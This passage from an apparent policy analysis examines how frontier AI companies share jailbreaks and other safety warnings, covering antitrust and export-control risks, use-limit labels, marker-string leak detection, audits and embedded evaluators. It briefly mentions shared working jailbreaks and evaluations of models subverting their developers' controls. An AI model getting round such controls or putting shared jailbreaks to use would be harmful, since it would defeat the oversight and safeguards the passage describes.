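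The subscribers accept that each company may slow its own work for safety. They also do not object to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They do object to competitors who "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", in the words of the complaint quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Their objection is close to the argument that defeated the engineers in 1978.

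The subscribers still have to show that four public expressions of support amounted to an agreement. Competitors who watch and follow each other without agreeing don't violate Section 1. The subscribers also say that a slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable, which may be hard to prove. Legal 500 describes another consumer case, about Google's search agreements, that failed because the plaintiffs had no evidence that better search options would have existed without the agreements. The AI suit would threaten information sharing more if the subscribers found messages in which the companies exchanged launch dates along with safety warnings.

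The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, mentions regular meetings. Competitors may meet to discuss a safety problem, but the accord is voluntary and can't change the Sherman Act. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies defended a scheme to raise petrol prices partly by arguing that government officials had known about it. The Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge or informal approval gave the companies no immunity. Meetings under the accord would therefore need the same agenda controls and limits on the use of shared information as any other meeting of competitors.

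### The case for an AI information-sharing centre

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI version of the information sharing and analysis centres that other industries use, with the Department of Homeland Security in charge.

A centre could include companies that the FMF leaves out, such as Hugging Face, whose investigators had no direct way to send a clue to every frontier developer in July 2026. Its staff could also remove a contributor's name and commercial details before passing on a warning. That would make it harder to use the exchange to coordinate prices or product launches, and would protect companies that report their own weaknesses.

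More members also mean more people who could leak a working jailbreak. Developers may share less if the government runs the centre, because they fear that regulators will see their failures. The 2015 Act offers some reassurance by exempting from public disclosure the indicators that companies share with the federal government, but that protection depends on Congress renewing the Act.

The Treasury Department's new clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, has the same weakness. It brings companies and operators of critical infrastructure together with government agencies to find and repair vulnerabilities quickly. Federal News Network reports that industry associations told House leaders the programme depends on the 2015 Act's protections. Gold Eagle could handle a software flaw that an AI model discovers, but a warning about a model's biological abilities would need a different channel and probably a different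 legal basis.

### Rules beyond US antitrust law

A US exemption wouldn't protect FMF members from competition law in the European Union, where they also sell their models. EU law forbids "concerted practices" as well as agreements, so the European Commission can pursue competitors over an information exchange without proving that they made a formal deal. A single meeting where rivals exchange sensitive plans can be enough. EU officials also consider how current, detailed and public the information is. A list of attackers' addresses should raise little concern, but a shared launch schedule could violate EU law even if nobody promised to follow it.

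Felstead suggests future research into the EU's block exemptions, which allow certain kinds of cooperation in advance, including some joint research. These exemptions are unlikely to support a general slowdown. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* (September 2026) reports that the EU's top competition official also raised the need to regulate AI companies.

Holland & Knight lists trade secrets and export controls among the other risks for companies that coordinate the pace of AI development, and both can also affect the FMF's exchange. A description of an unreleased model may be a trade secret, which loses legal protection if its owner doesn't take reasonable steps to keep it secret. A confidentiality clause and strict use limits help Company A show that it took such steps. They also make it easier to argue that Company B misused the secret if the description ends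 up in Company B's product plans.

Use limits are less helpful with export controls, which depend largely on what the information is and who receives it. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign employee inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. Company B could use a file only to repair its filter and still break the law by giving it to a foreign engineer without a required licence. Most jailbreaks are probably not controlled technology, but a file that also contains model weights or detailed weapons information might be. Company A should check for controlled material before it sends the file, because Company B's promise to use the file only for safety doesn't replace an export licence.

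## How limits on use are marked, checked and enforced

A limit on use has little effect unless the recipient's staff know it applies and someone can notice when they ignore it. Cybersecurity teams rely mostly on labels attached to each item. Programmes against child abuse and aircraft accidents rely more on an intermediary that controls who takes part. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has published its nine permitted uses, but has not published who checks that recipients comply or what happens to a company that doesn't.

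### Labels that travel with the information

The most common labels in cybersecurity come from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP). The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association of people who handle cyberattacks, published the current version in 2022. A message marked red is only for its individual recipients. Amber lets them share it with colleagues and clients who need to know, and a stricter form of amber excludes clients. Green allows sharing within a professional community, and clear allows sharing with anyone.

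These labels control onward sharing but not use. If Company A marks its repair-report jailbreak red and sends it to a manager at Company B, the manager can move up a product launch because of it without breaking any TLP rule. Company A could write "for filter training only" next to the label, but that limit would come from the note or a contract, not from TLP. FIRST doesn't police the labels. A recipient that ignores one mainly risks losing the sender's trust and future warnings.

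FIRST's Information Exchange Policy (IEP) covers more. The sender fills in a short record that software can read and apply. Company A might attach this one to the payment pattern it found among the attackers' accounts:

| Field | Value | Effect on Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Repair-report payment pattern | Identifies the policy |
| Start and end dates | 1 December 2026 to 1 March 2027 | The policy applies for three months |
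| Encrypt in transit | Must | It has to encrypt the pattern whenever it sends it |
| Permitted actions | Internally visible actions | It may search its logs, but may not do anything outsiders could notice |
| Affected party notifications | Must not | It may not alert the people or companies affected |
| TLP | Amber | It may inform colleagues and clients who need to know |
| Attribution | Must not | It may not name Company A as the source |
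| Unmodified resale | Must not | It may not sell the pattern in the form it received it |

The permitted-actions field has five settings, from no action to direct action that outsiders can see. The setting in this record lets Company B watch the matching accounts but not ban them, because a ban would alert the attackers. The field limits how visible an action can be, whatever its purpose, so it would also let a pricing analyst use the record to update an internal spreadsheet. Resale is the only commercial use that any field covers.

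FMF members could add a field for purpose, with the nine covered uses as its possible values. Company B's software could then block a file marked "safeguards" from a training run for a general coding model. This would prevent honest mistakes, though an engineer could still delete the field or copy the text into a new file.

### Child-safety signals in Lantern

Lantern limits the purposes for which participants may use shared information. The Tech Coalition, an association of technology companies that works against online child abuse, launched the programme in November 2023. Participants share signals about accounts and content that broke their rules on child sexual exploitation. These signals include usernames, email addresses, keywords and hashes of known images. Participants may use them to find and stop such exploitation, but not for advertising or to learn about a competitor's users.

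A signal gives a company reason to investigate but does not prove abuse. For example, a game company might ban an adult who tried to move a conversation with a child to a messaging app, and share his username. The messaging company then looks for the name, reviews what it finds under its own rules and decides whether to act. This review makes it less likely that one company's mistake will spread to all the others, as it could in the earlier example of the student banned by several AI companies.

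The Tech Coalition checks companies before admitting them, requires them to sign an agreement and train their staff, and reviews their participation. It also commissioned a human rights assessment from the consultancy BSR. Its most obvious sanction is to exclude a company, since it controls access, but it does not publish a scale of penalties. It publishes results, including those of a pilot before the launch, in which the file-hosting company Mega shared links to material it had removed and Meta used them to find and remove more than 10,000 accounts, profiles and pages.

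### Flight data in ASIAS

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the airlines created Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) in 2007. Airlines contribute flight recorder data and voluntary reports in which pilots and other staff describe mistakes. The non-profit research organisation MITRE holds the data, removes identifying details and looks for patterns, such as repeated terrain warnings on the approach to one airport. A board of government and industry members decides which studies MITRE may do.

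The programme exists only to improve safety. An airline can compare its own rate of some event with the combined rate of the others, but it can't see a named competitor's rate, so it has no competitor's figures to use in advertising. The participants also agree not to use the data for punishment. FAA regulations bar the agency from using data from approved flight-recorder programmes in enforcement actions against the airline or its employees, except over criminal or deliberate acts. If the FAA broke this rule, it would probably lose the case, and pilots would stop reporting their mistakes.

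A promise between participants can't stop a court from ordering one of them to hand over the data. In 2008, a federal court held that no privilege protected pilots' voluntary reports from disclosure to people suing Comair over a crash in Kentucky.

On 10 November 2026, Australia announced that it would require frontier AI developers to report incidents. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the announcement didn't address limits on how the government may use the reports. A separate government review recommended exploring protections for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities.

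### How the FMF's published rules compare

| Arrangement | Permitted purposes | Forbidden uses | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLP | Any | None; it limits recipients only | The sender, informally | Loss of trust |
| IEP | Any, within the permitted actions | Actions more visible than the sender allows; resale if the sender forbids it | The participants | Whatever their contract provides |
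| Lantern | Stopping online child sexual exploitation | Anything unrelated to that purpose | The Tech Coalition | Probably exclusion |
| ASIAS | Aviation safety | Punishment; comparison of named airlines | MITRE and a joint board | Loss of access or trust; FAA rules restrict enforcement actions |
| FMF | Nine safety and security uses | No published list; anything outside the nine | Not public | Not public |

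The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) describes permitted purposes in more detail than any of the others, but its public rules give much less detail on checking compliance. The FMF says it has built "legal and technical architecture" to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. This could include access controls, inspections and penalties, but none of the FMF's public documents describes such measures.

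The FMF also couldn't copy ASIAS's best feature for everything it shares. MITRE prevents many misuses by keeping the raw data and returning only patterns. An airline can act on a pattern, but Company B needs the actual prompts to test and train its filter. The FMF could use MITRE's method for statistics, such as how often each kind of jailbreak works across the six companies. But once it has sent Company B a working jailbreak, whether the limit on its use is followed depends on what happens inside Company B.

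### How a company could notice a breach

#### Access logs and separated teams

Company B could keep Company A's record in one restricted folder and log everyone who opens it. If a product manager appears in the log, an auditor can ask why. The log is less useful when a permitted reader commits the breach. For example, a security engineer could open the file for a good reason and later mention Company A's unreleased model to a product manager.

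Separating teams reduces this risk. Companies negotiating a merger often use a "clean team", a small group that may see the other side's sensitive information but doesn't set prices or plan products. Similarly, Company B could let its security team read the record and pass on only an instruction, such as "block these prompts".

Keeping shared safety information away from people who make commercial decisions is easy enough for jailbreaks but harder for capabilities of concern. A warning that a competitor's next model can write attack programs should reach whoever decides whether the company receiving it can safely release its own model. That person usually knows the launch schedule and can't forget the warning when discussing it. The company could give them a list of tests to run without explaining why, although an experienced person might guess the reason.

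A waiting period can help enforce limits on use when people change jobs. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include disclosure of conflicts of interest and "cool off periods" for outside assessors. FMF members could apply similar rules to an employee who reads competitors' warnings and then wants to move to the product team.

#### Marker strings

The random sequences that help keep test files out of training can also reveal who leaked or trained on a file. If Company A sends a file to five companies with a different sequence in each copy, and one copy turns up on a hackers' forum, Company A can tell from the sequence which company received that copy.

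To detect training, Company A could generate 1,000 random sequences, put one in Company B's copy and keep the other 999 secret. Later it measures how much probability Company B's model assigns to each. If the model never trained on the file, the sequence in the file has only a 1-in-1,000 chance of ranking first:

p = (1 + number of secret sequences that rank at least as high) ÷ 1,000

If the sequence ranks first, p = 0.001, which is strong evidence that it was in the training data. But the test needs the model's probabilities for text that the tester chooses, and a commercial service may not provide them. The model may also fail to memorise a sequence that appears only once in its training data. Company B may also rewrite the prompts to make synthetic data, which would remove the sequence.

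#### Why use in training is the hardest to detect

Training a model on shared information is harder to detect than most other misuses, which leave evidence that an outsider or an auditor can find. An advertisement is public, and changing a launch date usually involves meetings and messages. Training leaves only changed weights, which nobody can trace to one contributor's file, and this also makes deletion very difficult.

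Even proof that Company B trained on the file wouldn't prove a breach. Company B could answer that it trained its coding model to refuse the jailbreak, which is a permitted use. Forbidden training might use the same prompts and the same model, and differ only in the responses, which are in Company B's private dataset.

The model's behaviour is also poor evidence, because the shared examples are usually too few to change test scores noticeably. Even if Company B's model became much better at completing repair reports, the improvement might come from thousands of ordinary reports that Company B bought.

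The best evidence is therefore a record that Company B makes before training. For every run, the company could list the shared files it used, the covered use it relied on, the kind of response in each example and the person who approved the run. An auditor could compare the list with the stored training data. An engineer could still falsify the list, but would have to do so deliberately, whereas someone could put a file in the wrong folder by accident.

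#### Audits for the contributor

Company A has the strongest interest in an audit of Company B's training data, but it is the worst choice to carry it out because its staff would have to look at some of a competitor's most valuable secrets. That would create a bigger antitrust problem than the one the use limit was meant to prevent. An independent auditor could examine the data instead and tell Company A only whether Company B had complied.

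The auditor would have to check many runs. Suppose Company B did 200 training runs in a year and misused shared data in four of them. An auditor who picks 20 runs at random has about a 35% chance of including at least one of the four. With 100 runs, the chance rises to about 94%. A program could search the records of all 200 runs for the shared files and their markers, and the auditor could then read the suspicious ones. The program would miss rewritten prompts unless Company B had labelled them with their source.

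### What a breach could cost

If few breaches are discovered, a penalty has to be much larger than the gain from a breach to deter companies. Suppose Company B would gain $1 million from a misuse and has a 5% chance of being caught. If the company considers only money, the penalty must exceed $20 million to deter it.

Company A could sue for breach of contract, but it would normally have to prove its loss, and a competitor's gain from one jailbreak is hard to measure. The contract could set the damages in advance, as long as the amount is a reasonable estimate of the loss and not a punishment. The 2015 Act requires recipients to follow a contributor's restrictions on some of this material, but it sets no fine.

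The companies could also exclude Company B, but this would hurt its customers, because the developer of the model they use would no longer receive warnings. It would make more sense to withhold descriptions of unreleased models, which have the most commercial value, and keep sending urgent jailbreaks. The members' representatives sit on the FMF's board, so Company B might help decide its own case unless the contract gives such decisions to someone else.

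Contributors can also respond to misuse informally by sharing less. This probably deters some misuse, since all six companies benefit from warnings. But Company A can stop sharing on suspicion alone, and the other recipients then lose its warnings too.

Company B's employees are the most likely to notice a breach, and they need to know that they can report it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi writes that OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety, and sees a possible chilling effect. The dismissals had no reported connection to the FMF, but an engineer who found a competitor's prompts in the wrong dataset might still hesitate to tell anyone outside the company. The FMF agreement could protect reports to the contributor or to the FMF, but no public document mentions such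 a rule.

### What outsiders can verify about the first year

In November 2025, eight months after the FMF announced the agreement, the Future of Life Institute concluded that "details on implementation and use are unclear". It repeated this finding in its entries for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The table of May 2026 clarified much about use, but outsiders still don't know how the agreement is implemented, including who may open a record, how long a recipient may keep it or whether anyone inspects the recipient.

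In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum said that shared information had "supported firms' efforts" to improve safety and security. In May, it made the stronger claim that this information "has led to concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". Neither document names an improvement or gives a before-and-after result. The stronger claim may reflect progress made in those three months, or only a change in wording.

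The claim is plausible, given how well training on attack data worked in published experiments. But the FMF's members fund it and have an interest in showing that voluntary sharing works, so its claim alone is weak evidence of the size of any improvement. The claim also doesn't show that recipients kept to the use limits, because a company could use a shared jailbreak to repair its filter and also misuse it elsewhere.

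The FMF could publish useful figures without revealing any attack. Suppose it sent 40 jailbreaks to each of five recipients, for a total of 200 tests. If the jailbreak worked in 90 tests, and the recipient already knew about it in 30 of those, sharing may have led to repairs in the other 60 cases. The true benefit would be smaller, since the recipients would have discovered some of the jailbreaks themselves a few weeks later. The Tech Coalition already publishes yearly counts for Lantern, but counts can also mislead, because removing an innocent person's account adds to the total.

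An outside reviewer could check the FMF's figures against the confidential records. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a similar reason for outside review. Some safety information would help attackers or competitors if made public, so evaluators see it and publish their conclusions.

### Whether embedded evaluators could check compliance

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company, with access to internal systems, but for an outside organisation. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised such access in September 2026. The arrangements they have announced since then differ a good deal:

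| Evaluator | Company | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | The company's risk assessments | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run | One training run in the first phase |
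| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models work against their developers' controls | Four months; pre-approved staff contacts |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of its alignment tests | Six weeks; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

None of these evaluators has announced a check of the FMF's use limits. thezvi's broader criticism of the OpenAI programme is that none of the four assessments covers whether the company keeps its own safety commitments.

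Some evaluators could nevertheless see useful evidence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's assessors may receive source code and training data, depending on what each needs. Apollo Research will see selected training data and records of how OpenAI intervened in training. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will look for signs of models subverting control. If its remit were wider, the team could search for marker strings or compare shared files with a training run's data.

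METR's position at Anthropic is stronger. According to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, six METR employees have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly challenge a redaction without revealing the redacted text. A contributor could reasonably trust a compliance report written under those terms.

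Misuse in product planning would be harder to find, because much of the evidence is in what employees tell each other. Assessors at OpenAI have no access to Slack, the company's internal messaging system, according to Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale, quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told the broadcaster that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

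Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. It can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. This rule might be tolerable in a technical study of models, but it would badly weaken an inquiry into why a company moved a launch date.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* offers a better way to handle refusals. Transluce will publicly list the access it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions. OpenAI may ask for redactions, but a committee of its foundation's board will receive the full report. An FMF auditor could similarly give its full report to the contributor or an independent panel.

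Time is another constraint. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site and left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output often missed key details. Checking a well-kept list of shared files is a smaller job than that investigation, but reading a year of product discussions would be a much larger one.

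An evaluator would also need the contributor's permission to open shared prompts. Members could give this permission by naming approved inspectors in the FMF agreement. METR already has arrangements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so in principle it could compare what one sent with what the other used for training. Both companies would have to agree, since METR would otherwise be using one client's secrets to investigate another.

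### Whether the planned standards body could do it

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). In the latest detailed reports, from later that month, SAFA was still only planned.

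李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's report, lists the tasks under discussion for SAFA. It would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, work out how companies should put their voluntary safety commitments into practice, and certify independent auditors. The last two could help the FMF, because SAFA might turn "for safety and security purposes only" into a list of records that a company has to keep, and its certified auditors could inspect them. However, none of the reports mentions the FMF's use limits as one of those voluntary commitments.

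Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are modelling their planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokerage firms. FINRA can fine a firm or expel it, and expulsion is a serious threat because the law requires most firms that deal with the public to belong. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three developers also wanted federal oversight at first, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. Nobody has set out what powers SAFA would have to enforce its standards. If membership stays voluntary, a company that dislikes a penalty could leave.

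SAFA would also start with only some of the companies that the FMF agreement binds. Amazon and Microsoft aren't among its planners, and 李 reports that the first assessments aren't expected to include Meta. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) adds that Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wants each company to take responsibility for its own products. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could let SAFA's auditors check how they use each other's warnings. The FMF would need consent from Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, or a different inspector, to check how those three use the warnings they receive.
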